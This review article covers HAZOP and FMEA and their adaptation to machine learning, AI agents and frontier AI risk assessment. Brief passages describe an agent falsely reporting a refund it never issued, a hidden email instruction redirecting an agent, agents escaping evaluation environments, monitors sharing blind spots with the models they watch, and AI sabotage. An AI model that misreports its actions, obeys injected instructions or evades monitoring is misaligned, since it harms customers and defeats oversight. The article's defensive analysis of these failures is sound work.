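# HAZOP and FMEA as Risk Assessment Methods for Frontier AI

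## How a HAZOP works, and its use on machine learning

Engineers use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for ways a system could go wrong, usually before it is built. HAZOP began in the British chemical industry in the 1960s, and FMEA in American military procedure in the 1940s. Both spread well beyond their first users, and researchers have tried both on machine learning, where software learns its behaviour from data. It is less clear how useful they are for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them.

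A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of ammonia, or a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a reactor that has lost its cooling. In a risk assessment, people identify the risks, analyse their causes, consequences and likelihood, and then judge whether they are acceptable. The flow chart in the New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) follows the same order, from hazard identification through estimates of likelihood and consequence to a comparison with set criteria. HAZOP belongs mostly to the first step. The team produces a list of things that could go wrong and some rough judgements about them, but rarely a probability.

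Methods also differ in the direction of reasoning. In a bottom-up method, the analyst starts from parts or steps and reasons forward to effects on the whole, such as what happens to a plant if a valve sticks. In a top-down method, the analyst starts from the harm and reasons back to its causes. In fault tree analysis, the usual top-down method, the analyst writes "vessel bursts" at the top of a page and works down through the combinations of events that would cause it.

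### From a phenol plant to an international standard

In the 1960s Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was building much larger plants than before, and some of them barely worked. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes one that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied critical examination, a technique ICI used on management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months. They began by asking what alternatives there were to each feature of the design, and later asked instead how the plant might deviate from the design, which became the basis of HAZOP.

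Crawley puts the phenol study in 1964 and the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant, in 1968. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) places the origin later, in the 1970s, and *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) places it in the early 1970s, probably because outsiders first heard of the method in that decade. H. G. Lawley published the first open paper on it in 1974. That same year, the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first course outside ICI, which filled up because an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works had just killed 28 people. An industry guide followed in 1977.

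Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser, said he did not invent HAZOP, though he sometimes gets the credit. In Flavell-While's profile, *Trevor Kletz* (2012), he explains that he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in Gee's study, and became an advocate only later. His 1983 book did much to establish the name. The international standard IEC 61882, published in 2001 and revised in 2016, sets out the terms and the procedure.

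### The procedure

A HAZOP is a series of meetings in which a team examines a drawing that shows every pipe, valve and instrument in a plant. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) call for a team of five to eight people, including design engineers and the staff who will operate the plant, led by a chair who knows the method well and is independent of the operator. A medium-sized plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes about 40 meetings.

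The team divides the drawing into nodes, sections small enough to discuss one at a time. For each node the designer explains the design intent: what this stretch of pipe or this vessel should do, and under what conditions. The team then picks the parameters that matter there, such as flow, temperature, pressure or level, and combines each with a fixed list of guide words. Seven are standard:

- "no": none of the intent happens
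- "more" and "less": a quantity is too high or too low
- "as well as": something extra happens
- "part of": only some of the intent happens
- "reverse": the opposite happens
- "other than": something else happens altogether

The team combines a guide word with a parameter to make a deviation, such as "no flow", and skips pairs that mean nothing, such as "reverse temperature". Guide words about time and order, such as "early" or "before", help with batch processes.

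For each deviation that remains, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, in that order, and decides whether anyone needs to act. Mocellin and colleagues add that the team should work out the consequences as though the protective equipment were absent, and weigh the safeguards afterwards. Otherwise, the team might write "alarm sounds" under consequences and never find out how bad the event would be without the alarm.

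The team also has to avoid solving problems during the meeting. Under the New South Wales guidelines, it should record the problem, name a person to deal with it, and move on. A HAZOP depends heavily on its chair. Crawley complains of chairs who recite "no flow, more flow" in a monotone, and prefers a concrete question, such as what would happen if this pump tripped. He also warns that fatigue can overtake a team within five minutes, and says the chair should then stop, even in the middle of a node.

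### One node worked through

The example reactor, from a University of Michigan (2021) student exercise, makes nitroaniline in batches from ammonia and a chlorinated compound. The reaction gives off heat, so a cooling jacket holds the vessel at 175 °C. The contents are at about 500 psi, some 34 times atmospheric pressure. The node in this example is the cooling-water line, which runs from a supply main through a pump, a control valve and a non-return valve to the jacket, and then to a return main. The intent is to remove heat as fast as the reaction makes it, for as long as the reaction runs. The entries below are illustrative, with several causes taken from the lists in Mocellin and colleagues and the details of the line invented.

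| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences without safeguards | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump trips; control valve closes; blockage; pipe ruptures | Contents heat up, the reaction speeds up and runs away; pressure bursts the vessel and releases chemicals | Low-flow alarm; standby pump; relief valve | Check that the standby pump has its own power supply; check that the relief valve is large enough for a runaway |
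| Less flow | Fouling; partial blockage; valve sticks half open | Slow rise in temperature, ending in the same runaway | High-temperature alarm | Raise the set point of the low-flow alarm; inspect for fouling |
| Reverse flow | Supply main loses pressure while the return main keeps it, and the non-return valve leaks | Warm water runs back through the jacket into the supply main; cooling weakens here and for other users | Non-return valve | Test the non-return valve on a schedule; fit a meter that shows direction |

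In the first row, the deviation is "no flow" and pump failure is listed as a cause. Starting from the deviation matters because a team that started from the pump might never consider the closed valve, which also cuts off flow to the jacket. The team would also notice that a batch reactor already holds all its ingredients, so nobody can stop the reaction by shutting off the feed, and safety depends heavily on the relief valve.

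"Less flow" is in some ways more dangerous than the total loss of flow in the first row, because it is harder to detect. As the pipe fouls, the controller opens the valve wider to compensate, so the temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open. An alarm set to detect a total loss of water would not sound at any point. Few people would think of "reverse flow" unprompted, and a meter that ignores direction would show normal cooling.

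The failure in the first row occurred in the accident at T2 Laboratories on 19 December 2007, which another University of Michigan (2021) module recounts. The operator could not start the cooling water as the reactor reached 360 °F (182 °C). The temperature kept rising, and hydrogen came off faster than a one-inch vent line could release it. Then a second, previously unknown reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. A HAZOP of the cooling jacket would have reached "no flow" within minutes, but the guide words could not have revealed the second reaction, and a team unaware of it would have understated the consequences.

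In every row, the team starts with the deviation, reasons back to its causes, and then reasons forward to its consequences. Mocellin and colleagues class HAZOP as inductive, which means reasoning forward, but that describes only half of the work. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) is a catalogue of risk strategies for systems built on large language models. It describes FMEA, in which the analyst starts with the failure of a part, as "bottom-up", but does not use that label when defining HAZOP.

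### How much a HAZOP misses

The New South Wales guidelines say that the guide words will take a team through "every conceivable way" in which a plant could depart from its design. Mocellin and colleagues warn against this belief, arguing that HAZOP's formal structure gives practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. The evidence is limited and old, but it suggests they are right.

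The most direct test is a Finnish study by Suokas and Pyy (1988), *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods*. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which of the contributing factors four methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, an analysis of operators' errors and a checklist-like tree of management failings. Overall, the methods would have identified a little over half of the factors (a score of 0.55). They did best on physical equipment (0.66), worse on human actions (0.49) and worst on management and information (0.33). Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

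The 0.55 is uncertain because nobody ran a HAZOP for the study. People who already knew what had gone wrong assigned the scores by judgement. The scores also pool four methods, so HAZOP alone could do better or worse. Incident files are a skewed sample too, because they leave out hazards that designers found and removed. Still, the drop in scores from equipment to management is large, and it fits a method that starts from a drawing of pipes.

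Crawley, a co-author of the standard guide to HAZOP, describes cases where the method caught a hazard and cases where it missed one. In 1984 a HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform showed that a surge of gas could blow out a liquid seal, so the designers deepened the seal. On Deepwater Horizon, which had an off-the-shelf version of the same equipment, the seal blew out. In another case, the HAZOP of a refrigeration plant missed that the spring in a drain valve was too stiff for the oil to push open.

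Crawley also suggests a rough model of how often a team misses a fault. Many faults come up twice, under different combinations of guide word and parameter. If the team has probability S of spotting the fault each time, it misses it both times with probability (1 − S)², which is 4 per cent when S is 0.8. This assumes the two chances are independent, and Crawley's own valve example shows why they often are not. The symbol on the drawing did not indicate what kind of valve it was, so no guide word would have helped a team that had only the drawing. He recommends FMEA for critical equipment of this sort.

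Newer work has not settled how often HAZOP studies miss hazards. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), which covers Indonesian oil and gas facilities, reports that teams identify safeguards better when they revalidate a study, but this finding concerns safeguards rather than missed hazards. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the leader of a review primarily responsible for its quality, and adds that a badly run organisation can also spoil the outcome. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other methods of its era rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that computers and changed human roles have made incomplete.

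### Computer vision

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues made the first extensive use of HAZOP on computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They wanted to know which situations a set of test images should contain, since nobody can test every possible image. They chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees because it works when people know little about a system at the start, and because its guide words stimulate ideas.

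The team treated information as the thing that flows, in place of the fluid in pipes. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects, enters a camera and ends up as data in an algorithm. A hazard is anything along the way that causes information to be lost. The team divided this chain into seven locations with 52 parameters between them. They kept the seven standard guide words but reinterpreted them. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture means a blank wall, on which the algorithm finds nothing to match. They also added five entries for arrangement in space, which pipes had not required, such as "close/remote" and "in front of/behind". Another five covered time, including "faster/slower" and words for regular and irregular flicker.

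Seventeen guide words times 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. At least three authors covered each location and compared their results, and the exercise took a year. It produced 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several readings. The list kept changing. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) gives about 1,500 potential weaknesses, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) gives over 1,000 entries.

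The team then tried the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and searched three well-known test sets for them. They found 34 in the first and 57 in the second. The third, a set of street scenes called KITTI, had the most with 76, only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. The missing entries are the paper's most useful result, because each one describes a test image that someone could make.

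To check whether the hazards were real, the researchers ran six stereo algorithms and compared errors inside the marked areas with errors over the whole image. Errors were higher in the marked areas in all 18 comparisons, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same errors as the whole image, so patch size did not explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because more than half of its pixels had no correct value to compare with.

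So the entries that experts could find in the images do mark hard spots. The experiment did not measure how many hard spots the list leaves out, which is the question the Finnish study examined for chemical plants. All six algorithms were also hand-designed matching procedures, not trained neural networks. CV-HAZOP is evidence about testing the surroundings of a vision system, where the physics of light provides well-defined parameters for the guide words.

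### Guide words inside a learned system

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP within the learned component. The case study is an underwater robot that finds a dock by camera, using the YOLO neural network to detect objects. The researchers split the analysis into three levels and ran a HAZOP on each.

At the level of the whole system, the procedure is almost unchanged. The node is the data link from the camera, the deviation is "no action", the hazard is an erratic path through the water, and a cause is the loss of sensor data. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. The middle level covers building the network, with nodes such as data collection and labelling. Here "more" and "less" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The team also needed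 new guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). Sabotage therefore has its own guide word, whereas in a chemical plant it is one of many causes of a deviation.

The third level is the network's interior. In networks of up to five layers, each layer is a node, and in larger ones, each block of layers is a node. The results at this level are weak. "No flow" is a condition an engineer can trace along a drawing, whereas "wrong extracting", in a block that picks out features of an image, hardly narrows down what the fault is. The entries are correspondingly general: the output is wrong, a setting may be unsuitable, and tools for explaining networks may help to locate the fault.

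Linking the levels is also hard. Qi and colleagues propose that a shared guide word may indicate a causal link from the higher level to the lower. For example, "no action" at the level of the whole system might explain "no localisation" at the middle level. They concede that experts choose guide words subjectively and that the rule works only in the ideal case. Their probability model uses made-up numbers, and they don't report how many hazards their method found or missed compared with any other method.

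More recently, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* listed HAZOP among the formal procedures available to builders of language-model systems. Other researchers have used language models instead of human experts to draft the hazard analysis. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, objects that these tools start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", while an open-ended instruction can lead to behaviour that is not on any list. It proposes reasoning over combinations of attributes instead, which is similar to combining guide words with parameters.

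### An illustration: an agent's tool calls

In an invented example, an AI agent (a language model that acts by calling other software) answers customers' emails for a shop and can issue refunds through a payment tool. The node is the refund call. The intent is that the agent checks the order and then makes one call that sends the amount owed to the customer who paid.

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause |
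|---|---|---|
| No | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way and never makes the call | The tool returned an error that the agent ignored |
| More | Two refunds go out | The first call timed out and the agent tried again |
| As well as | The agent refunds the money and also changes the delivery address | The email contained a hidden instruction |
| Part of | The refund covers one item out of three | The agent read only the latest message |
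| Reverse | The tool charges the customer | The agent entered the amount with the wrong sign |
| Other than | The money goes to another customer | Two orders had similar numbers |
| Before | The refund goes out ahead of the order check | The customer's email said the check was complete |

The second row already suggests an action: give each refund a unique number, so that the payment tool can reject a repeat.

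## How FMEA works, and its use on machine learning

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a product or the steps of a process, asks how each one can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the whole. A failure mode is one way of failing. A valve, for example, can stay shut, stick open or leak, and the team records each of these in its own row of a worksheet.

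### From munitions to cars

The US armed forces described FMEA in 1949, in procedure MIL-P-1629. Many later accounts give other origins. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide for military contractors, credits NASA, and other histories start in the late 1950s or early 1960s. NASA issued a procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966.

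The numbering of the documents may explain the confusion. A 1974 military standard for ships, MIL-STD-1629, had almost the same number as the 1949 document. Its successor, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), lists only the 1974 standard and one from 1977 as predecessors on its cover, so tracing the method back from there doesn't lead to the 1949 document.

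Civil aviation had its own version by September 1967, when SAE International published *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967). Ford brought FMEA into car making in the 1970s, after the scandal over fuel-tank fires in its Pinto. An international standard (now IEC 60812) followed in 1985, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, published a manual for carmakers in 1993. The Department of Defense withdrew its own standard in 1998, though military and space engineers still use it. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their manuals into one handbook, which most large Western carmakers now accept.

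### Design, process and criticality

A design FMEA covers the parts of a product, and a process FMEA covers the steps of making it. For a car brake, the design FMEA might list "seal hardens with age", and the process FMEA might list "worker fits seal backwards". Carmakers do both because a factory can follow a bad design without making any mistakes.

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a ranking. Where engineers know how often a part fails, the Reliability Analysis Center's guide gives a formula for the criticality of each failure mode:

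C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that this form of failure leads to the loss in question, and t is the operating time. The guide's example is a type of transistor in which 9 per cent of failures are open circuits. If the transistor fails twice per million hours, the mission lasts 1,000 hours, and an open circuit ends the mission half the time, then C is 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.000002 × 1,000, or 9 in 100,000. The multiplication is valid because every factor is a rate, a duration or a probability. When nobody knows the failure rates, the analyst uses judgement to pick one of the guide's five levels of likelihood, which range from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

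### Two rows of a worksheet

Carmakers usually rank failures by a risk priority number (RPN) instead. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to detect), then multiplies the three scores to get an RPN from 1 to 1,000.

The invented rows below cover the cooling-water control valve on the reactor from the HAZOP example. A real worksheet runs across the page, with one row for each failure mode.

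| Worksheet column | First failure mode | Second failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Let water through to the cooling jacket | Keep the water inside the line |
| Failure mode | Valve closes and stays shut | Valve stem leaks |
| Effect | The jacket gets no water, the reaction runs away and the vessel can burst | Water drips on the floor and corrodes nearby fittings |
| Cause | The compressed air that drives the valve fails | Worn packing around the stem |
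| Existing control | Low-flow alarm | Monthly inspection |
| Severity | 10 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 5 |
| Detection | 2 | 5 |
| RPN | 40 | 100 |
| Action | Fit a valve that springs open when the air fails | Replace the packing every year |

The team fills in each row as if everything else in the plant works. This keeps the number of rows manageable and makes FMEA good at finding single points of failure, which are parts whose failure alone can bring down the system. However, no row covers a combination of failures, such as a closed valve and a broken alarm. After someone carries out an action, the team scores the row again. The new valve might cut occurrence from 2 to 1.

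The RPNs rank the two failures in the wrong order, so a manager who started with the highest RPN would deal with the drip before the valve failure that can destroy the reactor.

### Why the multiplication is unsound

The three scores are ordinal, so they only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could therefore relabel the top severity score as 30 without changing the scale's meaning, because the order would stay the same. The closed valve would then have an RPN of 120 and rank above the leak. Since an arbitrary choice of labels can reverse the ranking, the ranking is a poor guide to the risks.

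Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, list further defects that the engineer J. B. Bowles had identified:

- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN. The largest is 1,000 and the next largest is 900, and no multiple of 11 can occur at all.
- Very different failures can share a number. There are 24 combinations of scores that give 120.
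- The effect of a small change in one score depends on the other two. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with action priorities. The team still gives three scores, but looks up the combination in a table that rates it "high", "medium" or "low". The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Both valve failures are rated "low", so the leak no longer outranks the closed valve, but ties with it. If the air supply failed more often and the occurrence score rose from 2 to 4, the closed valve would move up to "high", although its RPN of 80 would still be below the leak's 100.

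A lookup table needs only the order of the scores, so it avoids the faulty arithmetic. It can't correct a bad score or rate a failure the team never thought of.

### Whether two teams find the same failures

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two groups of staff from two hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each group carried out its own FMEA of the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups described the process in much the same way. Each found about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

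*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) lists the other differences. The RPNs added up to 1,165 in one group and 4,518 in the other, and the groups did not agree on the five worst failures. They listed 21 and 32 causes, with 10 in common, and made 26 and 39 recommendations, with 9 in common.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both groups missed. The second group found 17 of the first group's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If it found the same share of all failures, the total was about 147. Together the groups listed 83 different failures, which leaves about 64 that neither found. Biologists use this method to estimate a fish population from two catches, and it assumes that the catches are independent. Two hospital teams probably both notice the obvious failures, which would make the true total higher than this estimate. They may also have described some failures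 so differently that matches went uncounted, which would make the true total lower.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. This gap is surprising because a missed dose is about the simplest thing that can go wrong with a drug. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to "give the dose" would have revealed it immediately.

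These percentages come from one pair of teams and 22 incidents, so their exact values mean little. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) had two teams of pharmacists in Sri Lanka analyse how one hospital dispenses medicines. The teams found 48 and 42 failure modes, and the paper reports that 69 of the 90 were common to both. That can't be a count of distinct failures, because the two lists can share at most 42 items. The paper's table lists 24 common failure modes, which is still better agreement than in England. But the pharmacists all worked in the same department, and the same researcher led both teams' meetings. The teams also scored some shared failures very differently. For writing the wrong dose on a label, one team's RPN was 36 and the other's was 6, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

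FMEA is also slow. Westgard quotes a review by the English researchers in which a typical hospital FMEA took eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours of staff time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 analyses, completed eight, and dropped seven for lack of time.

### First uses on AI: audits and fairness

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) includes FMEA in a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The FMEA begins in the mapping stage, when the auditors work out who built the system and how, and they use the results to decide what to test first.

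The main change is what counts as a failure. A car part fails when it stops doing its job. Raji and colleagues say a product fails when it falls short of the company's stated principles, such as non-discrimination, even if it works as its engineers intended.

The paper's worked example involves an invented company, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., which wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. The analysis shows that failures would mostly affect particular people, such as those with autism or those whose culture expects a serious face in a photograph, even though the worst outcome at first seems to be a few annoyed customers. The auditors later find that 77.8 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which gives them a reason to test the detector on older customers. A second invented client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, where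 a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death.

Jamy Li and Mark Chignell extended the idea in 2022 with FMEA-AI, in which the analyst also records which groups of users each failure affects and how unfairly. Both proposals predate the current generation of AI systems. The photo booth example shows how an auditor would fill in the forms, but because the client is invented, it can't show whether the audit finds problems that a company would otherwise miss.

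### Treating development as the process

A design FMEA of a trained neural network has the same problem that Qi and colleagues had when they ran a HAZOP on a network's layers. Engineers can't state what each part of the network is supposed to do, so it is hard to say what would count as that part failing. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, avoid this problem in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025) by analysing how people build the model. They start from the car industry's process FMEA and replace the assembly-line steps with eleven machine learning steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from use.

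ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, already listed FMEA "at the process level" among its methods, but Schmitt and colleagues note that it offers little guidance on how to carry out an FMEA. They provide a worksheet with the failure modes, causes and remedies filled in, so a team only has to adapt it and add scores.

Step 5, preprocessing, is where engineers clean raw data and put it into a form that a model can learn from. The failure mode is "insufficient data preprocessing", and three guide words, much like those of a HAZOP, lead to three causes:

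| Guide word | Cause | Remedy in the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| Incorrect | Wrong scaling, which distorts relationships in the data | Automated tools for preparing the model's inputs |
| Too little | Too little work on choosing and preparing the inputs | A record of every change to the data |

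As an invented example of the first row, suppose a truck's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, loses some readings in heavy rain. An engineer deletes every recording with missing values, so the training data contain hardly any heavy rain and the truck drives badly in it. Severity is high. Detection is also poor, because the test data went through the same cleaning and contain no heavy rain, so the model's test results look fine. A standard procedure could include checking what the recordings with missing values have in common before deleting them.

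The other two remedies fit their causes less well. Recording every change helps someone find the mistake later, but does nothing about too little preparation. Automated tools can apply the wrong scaling as easily as a person can. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine learning experts already know most of the remedies and tend to apply them when performance drops. With the worksheet, they would go through the list beforehand, which could help a team in a hurry. As of 2025, Schmitt and colleagues had not shown this benefit and left a proof of concept to later work.

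The follow-up a year later, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds two steps. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses hazards at the level of the whole system. This fills a gap, since the original version began with data requests, before anyone had asked what harm the finished product could do. The other step covers how teams create ground truth (the correct answers that a model learns from) and reward signals (the scores that guide training by trial and error). The paper also supplies new scoring criteria, because teams had found the usual definitions of severity, occurrence and detection ambiguous when applied to machine learning.

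The abstract calls the method "proven" and illustrates its benefits with autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It reports no measured benefit, such as teams finding more faults with the worksheet than without it, or fewer failures on the road. It also doesn't mention a test like the one in the English hospitals, with two teams analysing the same project. Two teams given a worksheet with the failures already filled in would probably agree more, but partly because they copied the same list.

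### FMEA for AI agents

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that covers agents. They sort failures into four levels:

1. A technical component fails, for example when a model invents a source.
2. The agent's working loop fails. It picks the wrong tool, trusts an outdated memory or retries without end.
3. The agent's conduct breaks a rule, such as a limit on what it may access.
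4. A network of agents fails, or the people and rules governing it do.

A table then lists twelve failure modes with their typical causes, the signals that reveal them and the controls that limit them. The row for "unsafe actions" would apply to the refund agent from the HAZOP illustration. The causes in that row include ambiguous instructions and excess permissions, the signals include an attempted destructive call, and the controls include an independent gate that checks each action before it takes effect. For the shop, the gate would be a separate program that compares every refund with the order before the refund is paid.

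The table doesn't list effects or scores, so it is closer to a checklist than to a finished FMEA. Someone at the shop would still have to work out what each failure would do there and which failures matter most. Some rows record failures that have already happened. One covers agents that escape their evaluation environment, and Pan and colleagues cite incidents of this kind from July 2026.

Nobody has tested the AI-FMEA on an agent. The paper's three case studies cover how often human drivers took over from self-driving cars in California, an image classifier under attack, and simulated errors in a vehicle's perception software. All three use statistical models of failures, and none compares an AI-FMEA with the failures that later occurred. An occurrence score for an agent is a guess because, according to Pan and colleagues, the records needed to estimate failure rates for agents in use do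 not yet exist.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tried one part of FMEA, a four-level severity scale, on warnings from software that monitors an agentic system while it runs. The system checked accounting documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Over 220 runs, 10,210 minor findings went to automatic tracking and 243 serious ones went to a person, which cut the number that people had to review by a factor of 43. But the scale could only sort what the monitors detected, and the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together masked the difference.

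## What reviews for frontier AI companies recommend

Most of the HAZOP and FMEA work described so far concerns one product or one way of building it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have to consider harm to whole societies, and several groups of researchers have advised them which methods to borrow from other industries. These groups give conflicting advice on FMEA and pay less attention to HAZOP.

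### Ten techniques out of more than a hundred

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives the most detailed selection of risk assessment methods. It defines an AGI company as one whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as or better than people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths.

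They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques, and then searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs for more. They found over 100, though the standard already contained most of the popular ones. They used four criteria to shorten the list:

- The technique has to work for risks to society as well as risks to the business.
- It can't neglect unlikely events with very large consequences.
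- Its purpose can't be to keep people reliable at routine tasks, because AI companies seemed to have no routine task that could lead to catastrophe if someone did it badly.
- Traditional techniques for assessing hardware reliability are mostly out, because hardware failures seemed much less important for catastrophic risks from AI.

Among the rest, they favoured techniques that can deal with complex interactions, combine different people's views or help a company look ahead. Where several techniques were very similar, they chose one to represent the group. They ended up with ten:

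| Technique | What the company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects experts' forecasts in a structured way | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Ranks risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
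| Fishbone method | Starts from a risk and keeps asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws causes, consequences and their interactions | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Draws a risk's causes and consequences, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how events affect each other's likelihood | Encouraged |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Looks for unsafe control actions and missing feedback | Encouraged |
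| Checklists | Answers set questions before certain decisions | Encouraged |

HAZOP and FMEA are not among the ten techniques. Koessler and Schuett list both in the appendix, with other techniques they left out. Readers can easily miss this because the appendix explains how both methods work, and the paper's survey of earlier research cites Raji and colleagues on FMEA and Zendel and colleagues on HAZOP.

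Koessler and Schuett give nearly the same reasons for leaving out each method. They class both as traditional hardware reliability techniques that may be too simple for catastrophic risks, which involve complex interactions between events. They suggest that causal mapping or STPA may be more adequate. They also see an overlap with the fishbone method and bow tie analysis, which have the advantage of producing a diagram and allow more freedom than HAZOP because they have no fixed guide words.

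### Whether the reasons hold up

The objection about hardware is weak, especially for HAZOP. A HAZOP deviation can have causes other than broken equipment, and a process FMEA covers steps people carry out. Koessler and Schuett accept that most hardware techniques also work on other problems, so their case depends more on the other two reasons.

If simplicity rules out HAZOP and FMEA, it should also rule out the fishbone method. Koessler and Schuett concede that a fishbone diagram leaves out feedback loops and doesn't suit risks such as competition between companies. Suppose one company cuts its safety testing because a rival launched early, and the rival cuts its own testing in response. The diagram can show the launch leading to the first cut, but not that cut's effect on the rival. They also exclude fault trees and event trees (diagrams of what could follow from one event) as possibly too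 simple, even though they say that the fishbone method can be seen as a special type of fault tree and that a bow tie contains both kinds of tree.

They have good reasons for keeping the fishbone method. It is quick, and it works backwards from an effect to its causes, which most of the other techniques don't. But these reasons concern speed and variety among the techniques, and FMEA might also add variety.

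The overlap is the best of the three reasons, since a company with little time may want only one technique of each type. But the fishbone method starts from a harm that someone has already named. In the earlier refund agent example, a team that started with "money goes to the wrong customer" would find the mix-up between similar order numbers. It would have no reason to think of an agent that promises a refund but never issues it, which a HAZOP team would find with its first guide word, "no".

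Scenario analysis works forwards from a starting point to its consequences, but the suggested starting points are mostly developments in the wider world, such as technical breakthroughs and relations between the US and China. STPA examines a company's own system in detail, but Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" it because it takes a long time to learn and apply. They suggest starting with a bow tie. A company that followed their advice could therefore do much of its risk assessment before anyone examined its system piece by piece.

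Working without guide words can also make risks easier to overlook. Koessler and Schuett warn that a team that leaves a category out of a fishbone diagram will also miss the causes in that category. The English hospital teams that overlooked missed doses had no guide words to check against.

### Whether it is time to reconsider

Koessler and Schuett say that companies should reconsider hardware techniques if hardware becomes more critical, for example if safety mechanisms are built into hardware, one AI system keeps a dangerous one in check, or AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

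AI systems now keep other AI systems in check, at least partly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining classifier guards, models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour, including by AI systems.

FMEA suits a monitor of this kind better than it suits the model being watched, because the monitor has a definite job. A team can list the ways the monitor might fail, such as receiving incomplete logs or raising so many alarms that people stop reading them. However, a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may have the same blind spots, and then both would fail together. FMEA considers one failure at a time, so the team would have to remember to check for joint failures.

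The case is less clear for critical infrastructure. Anthropic expects sabotage by AI systems to be a concern mainly inside AI companies in the near term, and only "down the line" in government and other high-stakes settings.

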